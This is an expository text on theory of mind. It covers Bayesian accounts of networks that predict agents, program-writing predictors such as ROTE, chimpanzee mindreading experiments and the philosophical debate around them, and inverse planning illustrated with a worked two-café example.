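Ortega and colleagues explain why training like ToMnet's favours Bayesian predictions, even though nobody gives the network a list of types or programs it to apply Bayes' rule. Suppose a random agent comes from a species with α = 0.01, and its one observed move was to the left. Across all such training encounters, the agent goes left again about 96% of the time. Nothing else in the input helps with the prediction, so the network gets the lowest average loss by giving "left" a probability of 0.96, which it can learn from frequencies alone.

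The argument holds for longer histories too. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each action follows a given history across the whole population. Those frequencies are the Bayesian mixture prediction. The agents' hidden traits do not appear in the loss, so the network has to extract any information useful for prediction from the history.

ToMnet's design suits this calculation because its character embedding is a sum with one term for each past episode. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of separate episodes, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

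Ortega and colleagues also examined what a small network stores in memory as it learns to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. The best prediction for heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), which is the formula above with two outcomes and α = 1. In theory, the memory states should form a grid with one state for each pair of counts, so that heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state. When the researchers plotted the memory states of a trained network with 20 memory cells, the states formed a very similar grid.

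Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks (including a Dirichlet task with three outcomes) and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines. They picked tasks whose optimal behaviour they could calculate, and trained ten networks on each. The networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal solutions. The researchers then tried to translate the networks' internal states into those of the optimal solutions, and vice versa. The optimal solutions could reproduce the networks' computations well, but the networks could not always reproduce those of the optimal solutions. The researchers suspect that the networks keep unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses, because training does not reward them for forgetting.

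In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had internal states that matched the optimal ones fairly closely. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network ends up in a different internal state for each input history, so a second network can learn to read almost anything from that state. A match between internal states is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the matching quantity.

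Genewein, Delétang and Ruoss (2023) extended these results in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* by training networks on sequences whose statistics change without warning. The networks adapted after each change about as well as a Bayesian algorithm designed for such data. Similarly, an observer could presumably learn to follow an agent that changes its habits, if the agents in its training did so too. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), experiments have confirmed the Bayesian account for both older networks with memory and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

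The theory applies only if the network can represent the best predictor and training finds it. It also covers only agents from the same population as the training agents. Ortega and colleagues list performance outside that population as an open problem. For an agent with an unfamiliar trait or decision process, the prediction depends on how the network happens to generalize from its training, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the prediction will be right.

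### What success with held-out individuals establishes

Accurate prediction of held-out individuals does rule out some simpler explanations. An observer that could only recall how particular training agents behaved would have no basis for predicting a stranger. An observer that knew only the population average would make the same prediction for every stranger, however much it had seen of them. If seeing a few of an agent's moves improves the prediction, the observer has inferred a latent trait, a hidden property that differs between agents and affects what they do. If its errors with another species match those of a Bayesian calculation with the wrong prior, it has also learned what to expect of agents before seeing them act.

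An observer could succeed with new individuals while still relying heavily on memorisation. It could store 120 individual policies and weight them by how well each fits the new agent's behaviour. This takes more than recall, because the observer has to compare the stored policies with the new agent, but it doesn't require any general idea of why agents act as they do.

Good predictions alone do not show whether the latent trait is a goal, as it was for the planners, or a habit, such as going left or following the right-hand wall.

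### Predicting agents by writing programs

The argument so far depends on a stranger resembling a known type. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a harder case in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, because their observer invents the types after seeing the agent. They point out that we don't need to know where someone is going or what they think to predict that they will cross the road once they step into a crosswalk. Much everyday behaviour follows such routines, and a short program can describe a routine without referring to beliefs or desires.

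Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), has three steps:

1. A language model receives a record of what the agent encountered and did, and writes 30 Python programs that might explain it. Each program takes the current situation as input and returns an action.
2. ROTE weights the programs by Bayes' rule. A program's prior is the probability that the language model gave to its text. For each observed action, ROTE multiplies the weight by 1 − ε if the program predicted that action. Otherwise it multiplies the weight by ε divided by the number of alternative actions.
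3. ROTE runs the programs in the current situation and predicts the action with the most weight behind it.

The small number ε allows for an agent departing from its routine. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, for example, each additional action that a program gets right multiplies its weight by 45. ROTE also replaces programs that match none of the observed actions. The prediction has the same form as the mixture over known types, except that the language model supplies the types. The language model's training data contain many programs for agents in grid worlds, as Jha and colleagues note, so a new agent may be of a kind the model has already seen.

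The researchers tested ROTE in two environments. The first, Construction, is a fully visible grid world where agents can carry coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts for these agents, such as patrolling the edge clockwise, moving in an L-shape and carrying a green block to a corner. Three of the scripts plan routes with a standard search algorithm, and the others follow simpler rules. Ten people also played their own versions of the scripts without seeing the code. The second environment, Partnr, simulates a household in which agents controlled by language models do chores and see only part of their surroundings. There, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools, such as one for picking something up, the agent would use next.

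ROTE did better than three other methods in both environments. The first was a network similar to ToMnet, trained to copy behaviour. The second was a language model prompted directly for the next action. The third was AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then infers which of them fit. ROTE did better than the copying network even though that network had trained on other trajectories of the same ten scripts, while ROTE was given only the first 20 steps of the trajectory it had to continue.

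The table gives the highest accuracy among the language models and variants that Jha and colleagues tried. For Construction, this is the accuracy of predictions several steps ahead.

| Agents | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in Construction | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr | 54% | 33% | 5% |

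Guessing uniformly at random would be right about 17% of the time in Construction and 5% in Partnr, so AutoToM was close to chance throughout. With two of the three language models it scored zero in all these tests, which suggests that it failed to produce usable predictions. ROTE's lead over AutoToM is therefore poor evidence that inferring goals and beliefs is the wrong approach. It does show that programs can predict much of this behaviour without separately inferring goals or beliefs.

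Jha and colleagues checked whether ROTE's accuracy came merely from repetition in the agents' behavior. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and 0.30 with how often the agent returned to an earlier state. They call both correlations extremely low, but with a correlation of 0.30, repetition could still explain some of the accuracy.

In another test, ROTE watched a scripted agent for 20 steps in one environment, then used the same programs with the same weights to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different environment. It was less accurate than in the original environment, but again more accurate than the competing methods. This is the mildest kind of novelty, because the agent is familiar and only the environment is new. The programs can still predict the agent's actions because they are rules like "keep right until you hit a wall", which apply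 in any room.

### Where people still did better

In a further study, 25 people watched the recorded behaviour of other players and predicted what they would do next. On average, ROTE was about as accurate as the people. It did better on repetitive routines, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down. People did better on some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on the routine of patrolling the grid clockwise. Jha and colleagues caution that the division between routines and goals does not explain all the differences. The comparison was uneven because the people had first watched three other trajectories of the same agent.

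An observer with a variable for the agent's goal should have an advantage on a task like moving the pink blocks. The same goal requires different moves in every layout, so a rule that fits the first 20 steps may fail soon afterwards. A program can contain a goal and search for a route to it, but the language model has to generate such a program. The models in this study had only 8 or 16 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger ones might close the gap.

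The household results also depended on the language model. Forcing the programs into a rigid format of internal states and transitions reduced accuracy from 54% to 44% with one model, but raised it from 44% to 51% with another. Jha and colleagues stress the drop and suggest that inverse planning, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make observed actions sensible, may work better in such settings.

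### Are beliefs dispositions to act?

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions, but reply that this may be less of a limitation than it seems. The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle understood beliefs as dispositions to act. On that view, believing that a café is open means, roughly, being disposed to go there when you want coffee, to recommend it to others and so on. Inferring an agent's internal decision-making states, and the rules by which it moves between them, would then be functionally equivalent to inferring its beliefs. Jha and colleagues add that it remains to be tested whether ROTE's programs resemble how people reason about minds.

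The reply makes it hard to dismiss ROTE just because none of its variables is called "belief". But a disposition to go to the café depends on both wanting coffee and believing that the café is open, and a program that reproduces the behaviour captures the two together. To represent the belief alone, the observer would also have to capture what the same person would do if they wanted something else, and watching them pursue one goal for 20 steps may reveal nothing about that. So even on the dispositional view, a program can predict well without a variable for the belief.

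The internal states of these programs are also often unlike beliefs. One scripted agent sweeps back and forth across the grid and has a state for moving right and then down. This state disposes the agent to act, but it does not represent the world as being any particular way, so it cannot be false. One of ROTE's published household programs follows a simple behaviour rule, in which the agent explores whenever the exploring tool is available and otherwise checks whether to pick something up or put it down.

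Other programs may well contain goals. ROTE can have the language model summarise a trajectory before writing any code, and the published summaries begin with the agent's overall goal or strategy. A program that finds the nearest green block and carries it to a corner has something very like a goal variable, which a programmer could change from green to blue. Beliefs are harder to find. In Construction, every agent sees everything, so its beliefs about the layout are true, and an observer can predict its actions using the layout itself instead of those beliefs. In Partnr, agents can be wrong, but ROTE's overall accuracy does not show how well it predicts them when they are.

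### Stronger language models

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested more capable language models, asking twelve of them to reconstruct the programs behind 75 agents across five games. These programs were up to about 450 lines long. In each of five rounds, a model saw its target play against 20 opponents, could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing behaviour, and revised a single program meant to act as the target does. The researchers scored the difference between the two programs' actions from 0 (identical) to 1. GPT-5 reduced the initial difference by 72%, the most of any model, and the weakest model reduced it by 34%.

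Rahmani and colleagues also tried a method modelled on ROTE that generated five programs from a single round of observation and selected among them by Bayesian weights. With GPT-5, the average remaining difference was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for repeated revision. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.28, compared with 0.23. This is not a full test of ROTE, which used 30 programs, but it suggests that correcting a program where it goes wrong can work better than choosing among first attempts. GPT-5.5 reduced the difference to 0.08 with better software tools and more reasoning, so the approach can probably do better than it did with ROTE's small models.

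The reconstructed programs also helped the same language models design strategies against the agents. The models won more often with a reconstruction of the agent than with only the rules of the game, though less often than with the agent's real code. Such imperfect predictions can thus help an opponent without any account of the agent's mind.

Rahmani and colleagues warn that different programs can produce nearly identical behaviour, so a successful reconstruction may work quite differently from the original. In a game where snakes compete for food, GPT-5 inferred that its target avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when two are equally good. The target's code might contain these rules, or it might contain a goal of staying alive and a search for moves that achieve it. An observer cannot tell the two programs apart in situations where both choose the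 same move.

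## Can behaviour alone show that goals and beliefs are represented?

Psychologists who study animals faced this problem long before networks were trained to predict agents. A chimpanzee that anticipates what another will do may represent what the other wants and believes, or it may follow a rule about behaviour, and both often lead to the same choice. Much of the dispute has therefore been about whether researchers can put a chimpanzee in a situation new enough that it has had no chance to learn a rule for it.

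### A contest for food

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published the best-known experiment in 2001. As Heyes (2014) describes it in *Animal mindreading*, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited behind doors on opposite sides of an enclosure that contained two barriers. A person put food behind one barrier, on the subordinate's side. The subordinate always watched through its open door, but the dominant's door was open in only some trials. The experimenters then let both animals in, giving the subordinate a head start. A dominant chimpanzee does not let a subordinate take food that the dominant wants, so the subordinate should go for the food only if it expects the dominant to go elsewhere. Here the subordinate is the observer and the dominant is the agent.

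Subordinates got the food more often, and held back less, when the dominant's door had been closed. They also did better when the dominant had watched the person hide the food but had not seen the person move it behind the other barrier, and so had a false belief about where it was. In a follow-up, subordinates did better against a dominant that had not seen the food than against the one that had watched. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand something about how seeing leads to knowing.

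Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a behaviour rule explains all of these results. To work out that the dominant knows where the food is, the subordinate must first notice that the dominant was present and facing the food when the person put it in its current place. It can then predict what the dominant will do without thinking about knowledge, because dominants tend to go after food only if they were present and facing it when it was put there. The rule also covers the moved food, because the dominant was not watching when the food reached its current place, and the newcomer, which was not there.

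The philosopher Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the general argument as a chain. An observable situation s gives an agent a mental state m, which leads to a behaviour b:

s → m → b

Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so an observer has to infer it from the observable situation. But an observer that knows which mental state a situation leads to, and which behaviour follows from that state, has everything it needs to link the situation directly to the behaviour. For every explanation that includes mental states, there is therefore another that leaves them out and predicts the same behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem. Better controls do not remove it, because each control changes what an agent has seen by changing something observable, and a sceptic can add that change to the rule linking situations to behaviour.

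The behaviour rules in this argument can be quite sophisticated. Povinelli and Vonk think that chimpanzees form abstract categories, such as "threat display", and learn what usually follows, rather than learning isolated links between stimuli and responses. They also conclude that the most natural tasks are the least informative. Chimpanzees have competed for food all their lives, as their ancestors did, so food competition is where they are most likely to have a suitable rule already.

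Heyes worries that the subordinate in this experiment may simply be responding to how fast the dominant moves, since a dominant that knows where the food is probably heads for it faster. Povinelli's group also had trouble reproducing the results.

### The first five trials

An earlier experiment, done by Povinelli and two colleagues in 1990, shows how much can depend on when a situation stops being new. A chimpanzee watched someone hide food under one of four cups but couldn't see which one. One trainer, the Knower, stayed in the room while the food was hidden. A second trainer, the Guesser, then came in, and each trainer pointed at a cup. The chimpanzee got the food only if it chose the Knower's cup.

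Two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's cup, but they could have been following whichever trainer had been in the room. The researchers therefore ran 30 more trials in which both trainers stayed and the Guesser had a bag over his head. Averaged over these trials, the chimpanzees again preferred the Knower's cup, which looked like evidence that they understood seeing. But when Heyes and Povinelli later examined the trials in order, they found that the chimpanzees had performed at chance in the first five, so the chimpanzees had probably learned a second rule, about bags, during the test itself.

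### The goggles test

*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) proposed a test meant to exclude any such rule. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue, and can see through only one pair. From the outside, the pairs differ only in rim colour, and the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear either pair before the test. It also learns to choose the Knower's cup, as in the earlier experiment. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room and each put on one of the pairs while someone hides the food. The experimenters reward the chimpanzee on all of these trials or on none, whatever it chooses, so it cannot learn the answer from the rewards. If it understands seeing, it should choose the cup of the trainer wearing the goggles it could see through.

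Povinelli and Vonk endorsed the idea and suggested a version with buckets. A chimpanzee learns that it can see nothing with a red bucket over its head but can still see with a blue one. It then meets people wearing these buckets for the first time. If it begged only from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that it represented that person as seeing. They required that the cue in any such test be arbitrary and that the subject had never watched others behave when the cue was present.

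The goggles test introduces a new connection between a visible cue and a mental state. The people wearing the goggles need not be new agents in any of the six ways listed earlier. The observer has no past cases from which to learn a rule such as "people in red rims don't notice me", so it has to use its own experience with the goggles to predict what somebody else will do.

### Infants, apes and dogs

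*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks carried out with 18-month-old infants in 2008. One group of infants got to know an ordinary blindfold, and another got to know a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through when close to the eyes. A blindfolded adult then turned towards an object on the left or right. Infants scored +1 if they first looked at the same object, −1 if they looked at the other one and 0 if they looked at neither, over four trials. Those who knew the trick blindfold scored about 1 on average, and those who knew the ordinary one scored close to zero.

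In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined this method with a false-belief test for infants of the same age. The infants watched a film in which an actor saw an object go into a hiding place. The actor then put on a blindfold, and the object disappeared. Only infants who had experienced an opaque blindfold looked at the old hiding place, as though they expected the actor to search there. Both groups watched the same film, so it cannot explain the difference. Heyes suggested that infants who knew the trick blindfold might have found it less distracting, which would have made them more likely to notice the object's removal.

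Results with chimpanzees are weaker. Heyes reports that Vonk and Povinelli found no evidence of mindreading in a pilot experiment published in 2011, but they tested only two or three animals, with 16 to 24 trials each. Karg and colleagues tested 25 chimpanzees on a task modelled on the one used with infants, in which the experimenter held a mask in front of her face. The chimpanzees looked where she was facing in about 60% of trials, whether they had experienced the mask as opaque or as see-through. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze automatically because it takes so little effort.

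They then gave 18 chimpanzees a reason to care what the experimenter saw. She sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching in. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid of fine mesh. From where they sat, the chimpanzees could see through the mesh when the lid was open but not when it was closed, while the experimenter could see through the closed mesh from her side. Both lids therefore looked opaque to the chimpanzees when they chose, and a coloured frame helped them tell the lids apart.

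The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, or in roughly 13 of 24 trials, where guessing would give 12. The preference was statistically significant and did not grow over the trials, which counts against learning during the test. They did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent. They had no clear preference between an opaque lid and a transparent one when the experimenter was out of the room. But Karg and colleagues did not run this control with the mesh lid, so the chimpanzees may have avoided the mesh for some other reason. The effect is also too small to show much about what any individual chimpanzee understood.

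Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, adapted the false-belief version for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first saw a white cloth barrier up close, which was opaque for one group and see-through for the other. All of them then watched a film in which a person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor looked on. The actor went behind the barrier, and the costumed character moved the object to the other box and then took it away altogether. When the actor came back and reached out between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded for six seconds where the ape looked. The researchers calculated a score from the time spent looking at each box:

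score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that thinks the actor saw nothing should expect the actor to search the first box, and so look longer at it. An ape that thinks the actor saw everything has no reason to expect a search of either box. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, while those that knew it as see-through had no significant preference, and the groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). But 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so gave no data. The groups did not differ significantly in where they looked first: seven of 13 apes in the opaque group and six of 17 in the see-through group looked first at the first box.

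This is the most relevant of the ape results because it concerns a false belief, not just what someone can see now. It's also fragile. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that several attempts to reproduce a similar film test with human infants and adults had failed for this sequence of events. Their own result does agree with one they obtained earlier with apes.

Dogs gave no sign of passing this kind of test. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, showed pet dogs two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs remembered which was which. When an experimenter made chopping noises out of sight, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a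 second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food, but they did not prefer the piece that the opaque screen hid from her.

This failure is more informative than most because the memory check showed that the dogs had learned what the screens did and used this for their own purposes. It does not prove that dogs have no idea of seeing. In the first experiment, the experimenter had placed the buckets herself, so a dog could reasonably think she was referring to one she could not see. In the second, the dogs were free to eat both pieces of food.

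### Seeing or an unobstructed line

The philosopher Robert Lurz argues that a chimpanzee could pass the goggles test every time by reading behaviour, without thinking that anyone sees anything. It might have a concept of a direct line of sight, which exists whenever no opaque barrier stands on the straight line between an animal's open eyes and an object. It learns from its own experience that the blue-rimmed goggles are opaque, and then applies a rule it already had, that animals without a direct line to food do not go for it.

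In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) raises a related objection. A chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles may learn only that it cannot do things while wearing them, and conclude that others wearing them cannot either. Penn and Povinelli (2007) answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that failing to respond to a begging gesture is unlike bumping into a wall, so the chimpanzee needs the more general idea of not being aware of what is going on. Andrews replies that one could equally describe this as a lack of information, without mentioning minds.

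Heyes accepts that Lurz's account is coherent but does not find it plausible, because nobody has independent evidence that animals have such a concept of opacity. She thinks the account shows only that evidence never singles out one theory, which is true of every science. If someone found support for the account, researchers could test it with another experiment, perhaps using screens with different properties.

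Karg and colleagues point out that the rule would be hard to apply in their experiment. Because the closed mesh looks opaque to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee would have to work out that the mesh blocks its own line of sight but not the experimenter's. Imagining how a thing looks from somewhere else is close to what the rule was supposed to replace. Kano and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Lurz himself and colleagues, in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors. Because a mirror lets someone see an animal without a straight line between them, Kano and colleagues take this as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation, though they say that their own experiment cannot exclude it.

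The film requires a more elaborate rule, that agents search in the last place to which they had an unobstructed line. An ape that follows this rule must store a location for each agent, keep it when the object moves and use it to predict where the agent will go. That is a registration in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, and it meets much of the working definition of a belief variable. But none of these experiments changes what the agent wants. The dominant always wants the food, the experimenter always guards it and the actor always wants the object. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that an ape can combine the same belief with different goals.

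### One variable between many cues and many actions

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, argues that mind-reading must be a special kind of behaviour-reading rather than an alternative to it, since it is not telepathy. Whiten distinguishes it from other behaviour-reading by its use of an intervening variable, a single internal quantity that connects many cues to many actions.

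Heyes reproduces a diagram by Whiten that illustrates the idea. The left side shows three cues that a chimpanzee, A, might see: a second chimpanzee, B, hiding food at a place X; B watching a third, C, hide food there; or B watching C glance at X. The right side shows three ways A might respond. If B is a dominant rival, A doesn't bother racing to X, or pretending that X is empty while waiting for B to leave, because B already knows about the food. If B is a partner, A doesn't call to announce the food. A single box in the middle is labelled "B knows food is in X". Arrows run from each cue to the box, and from the box to each response.

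Without the box, A would need nine links, one from each cue to each action, rather than six. In general, m cues and n actions take m × n links without the box and m + n with it, so ten of each would take 100 links without it and 20 with it. When A learns that a new cue means that B knows, all the appropriate actions become available at once, whereas an animal without the box has to learn to link the new cue to each action separately.

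This suggests a test in which an animal is taught most of the diagram and then shown a new cue, to see whether the right actions follow. Heyes argues that an animal with separate links could pass. It may respond to the new cue because it looks like an old one. The cues may also have become associated, since an animal that hides food somewhere tends to glance at the place. Experiments with rats show that associations can spread indirectly in this way. The goggles test was designed to avoid both problems by using the colour of a rim as the cue, which resembles nothing relevant and has never accompanied anyone else's behaviour.

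Both sides also claim to have the simpler theory. Tomasello and Call say that one ability explains success on many tasks, whereas their critics need a new rule for each. Povinelli and Vonk answer that a mindreader needs all the same categories of behaviour, and concepts of mental states as well. Each theory can be simpler by its own side's measure, since one side counts rules and the other counts kinds of concept. In her 1998 article, Heyes argues that even if one theory were simpler, we would still need a reason to think that the simpler process is more likely in primates.

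The philosopher Elliott Sober tried to turn the argument about simplicity into a prediction. Andrews explains his proposal, which uses two tasks by Alicia Melis and colleagues in which chimpanzees stole food from a person. In one, they preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel instead of a transparent one. In the other, they preferred a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober would give the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. Let T mean that a chimpanzee chooses the opaque tunnel and D that it chooses the quiet door. If a single variable such as "the person will notice me" lies behind both choices, then one choice should make the other more likely, even when we already know what the chimpanzee was shown:

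P(D | T, stimuli) > P(D | stimuli)

If the chimpanzee has separate rules about tunnels and noises, the two probabilities should be equal.

Andrews objects that a behaviour-reader could have a unifying concept too. It might classify transparent tunnels and noisy doors together as situations in which others detect it, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, which doesn't require a mind. Its choices in the two tasks would then be correlated without any mindreading. They might also be correlated because a chimpanzee that is more cautious that day makes the careful choice in both. Karg and colleagues report that chimpanzees in the tunnel task chose the opaque tunnel only about 57% of the time, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

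### One experiment or many

Halina thinks the sceptics are asking for something no single experiment could provide. An accurate mindreader infers mental states from observable situations, so some rule about those situations will always fit its success. She compares this to a puzzle the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1958. If a scientific theory uses unobservable entities to connect observations, one can always drop the entities and keep the connections. Scientists still talk about such entities, and Halina sees no reason to treat chimpanzees' concepts differently.

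Her alternative is to compare experiments using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for what all cases of an effect have in common. Chimpanzees treat people and rivals as not seeing something when those individuals face away, have their eyes closed or are behind an opaque barrier. If these situations have nothing observable in common, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees respond to the mental state common to all three. She adds that supporters of the competing account make no predictions, because they propose a rule only after they learn the result.

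The second point is a fair complaint about how sceptics argue, but the first is less secure. Lurz points out that a direct line of sight is missing in all three cases, although Halina maintains that the experiments taken together have no such common cue. An animal that has lived among others for years could also have learned a separate rule for each case. Ten successes on familiar cues might come from one variable or from ten rules, so the method of agreement is more persuasive when some of the cues are new to the animal.

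### Usefulness and the look-up table

Some philosophers think there is no further fact to discover once we can predict a system well. Daniel Dennett calls predicting something by attributing beliefs and desires to it "the intentional stance". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. The attribution has to be useful. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is does not qualify, because it tells us nothing we did not already know.

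By the same reasoning, an observer attributes beliefs to others if we can predict the observer well by supposing that it does. On this view, the sceptics have already conceded a great deal. Halina quotes Penn and Povinelli as saying that nobody has ever disputed that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see. Heyes notes, however, that Dennett recommended the intentional stance to field researchers partly because it gives clues to the mechanisms that cognitive scientists should look for. That makes the stance a good way for people to describe chimpanzees, but it does not show that chimpanzees describe one another in the same way.

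Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the classic objection to judging a mind by behaviour alone. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. A machine stores the list. When a person types something, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block considers it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the list. Whether a system is intelligent therefore depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

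An observer could also work this way, using a table that lists the correct prediction for every possible history of an agent. It would pass every test in this section without a variable for goals, beliefs or anything else.

A common reply is that no such table could exist. With five possible actions per step, an agent can produce more than 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions from one starting point, so any real observer that predicts well over a wide range must use a shorter method. This is a good reason to rule out a pure table, but the shorter method might be a rule about lines of sight or distances, with no variables for goals and beliefs.

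The table also helps explain why novelty is useful evidence. If an observer fills its table from experience, a goggles trial is a missing entry, and a correct prediction shows that it has some other method. If the table was written in advance to cover every case, no trial is new to it, and the same prediction doesn't show this. Behaviour can therefore support a conclusion about what an observer represents only together with some knowledge of what it had the chance to learn. Researchers mostly have to guess at this for apes, which have unrecorded lives and a long evolutionary past, but they can check it for a trained network. This is why ToMnet's false-belief result was more interesting when its training contained no swaps.

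### What would change minds

Sceptics have set different standards. Povinelli and Vonk wanted a cue with no history, but in 2007 Penn and Povinelli also agreed that an animal would count as a mindreader if it grouped outwardly different behaviours by the mental state behind them. Andrews argues that chimpanzees have already met this weaker standard in Karg and colleagues' experiment, as have ravens in a 2016 study. The stronger standard requires the variable to represent a mental state as such. In her view, no behaviour could ever meet it, and even language would not help. She thinks the dispute rests on a false division, because in some cases knowing how behaviours are connected is the same as knowing about mental states.

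Heyes treats success in tests with goggles as a step forward but not as proof, and wants researchers to run the same tests with lifeless objects in place of agents. This kind of control has cast doubt on one apparent case of automatic mindreading. Human adults are slower to count the dots in a picture of a room when a figure in the room faces only some of them. But when Heyes and several colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, the effect was just as strong, so it may come from the way pointed shapes direct attention. She also suggests giving such tests to pigeons, which few people expect to read minds; if pigeons pass, the test probably measures something else.

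Kano and colleagues ask whether apes can anticipate mistakes about what an object is, as well as about where it is. An observer that attributes only registrations to agents should fail to predict what an agent will do when it mistakes one object for another. Someone convinced by Block's argument would still need evidence of how the observer arrives at its predictions.

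## How can an observer infer a goal and a belief it has never seen together?

To predict an agent whose combination of goal and belief it has never seen, an observer has to know how goals and beliefs lead to actions in general. Inverse planning uses that knowledge to infer the agent's goal and belief together from its actions. An observer that only stores a separate prediction for each combination has no prediction for a new one.

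A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a belief and works out which action would best serve the goal if the belief were true. Robots use planners to choose their own actions. In inverse planning, the observer runs a planner on the agent's behalf, once for each goal and belief the agent might have, and checks which of them fit the agent's actual choices. For a goal g, a belief b and a trajectory (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), Bayes' rule gives

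P(g, b | trajectory) ∝ P(g) · P(b) · P(a₁ | s₁, g, b) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, g, b)

P(g) and P(b) are the observer's prior probabilities for the goal and the belief, and the planner supplies all the other factors. This is the mixture over known types again, with each pair of goal and belief as a type. A network that learns its types from examples needs examples of each one, but a planner can compute the policy for any pair, including one that no agent has ever had.

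The observer also needs a prior that gives the unseen pair a positive probability. If the prior came from counting how often each pair occurred in training, a missing pair would have a prior of zero, and no evidence could raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Using separate priors for goals and beliefs avoids this as long as each half of the pair has occurred somewhere. But it also assumes that goals and beliefs are unrelated across the population, which is often wrong. Coffee drinkers, for example, probably know more than tea drinkers about when coffee shops open. A prior can allow for such correlations and still give the missing pair a positive probability.

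### Two cafés

Suppose a near café sells only coffee and a far one sells both coffee and tea. The near café is down a side street, so nobody on the main road can see whether it is open. The agent wants either coffee or tea, with probability 0.5 each. The observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent believing the near café is open and 0.2 to it believing the café is shut. The agent knows the far café is open and prefers a shorter walk. It takes its best option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

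Turning into the side street is the best option only for an agent that wants coffee and believes the near café is open. In the other three cases, the best option is to walk on to the far café, and the agent walks on.

| Goal, belief about the near café | Prior | Probability of walking on | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, open | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Tea, shut | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
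| Coffee, open | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Coffee, shut | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.58, gives the posterior. The most likely explanation is that the agent wants tea.

Later, the same agent is in another part of town. It can see that a nearby café, which sells only coffee, is open. A café farther away sells both coffee and tea. The agent picks the nearby one. An agent that wants coffee does this with probability 0.9, and one that wants tea with probability 0.1, regardless of what it believed about the café in the side street.

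| Goal, belief about the first café | Earlier product | Probability of picking the near café | New product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, open | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.22 |
| Tea, shut | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| Coffee, open | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.22 |
| Coffee, shut | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.50 |

The new products add up to 0.162. The probability that the agent wants coffee and believed the first café was shut has risen from 0.16 to 0.50, even if the observer has never met such an agent.

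Although the later choice did not involve the first café, it also raised the probability that the agent believed that café was shut, from 0.31 to 0.56. The choice showed that the agent probably wants coffee, and an agent that wants coffee is unlikely to have walked past a café it thought was open. This example illustrates Bennett's point about belief and desire.

The observer can now predict what would happen if only the belief changed. If the agent returns to the side street with the same goal and belief as before, the probability that it turns in is 0.28. If a friend has just told it that the café is open, the probability is 0.68. The observer has never seen this agent turn into that street, so it could not get 0.68 by copying the agent's past behaviour there.

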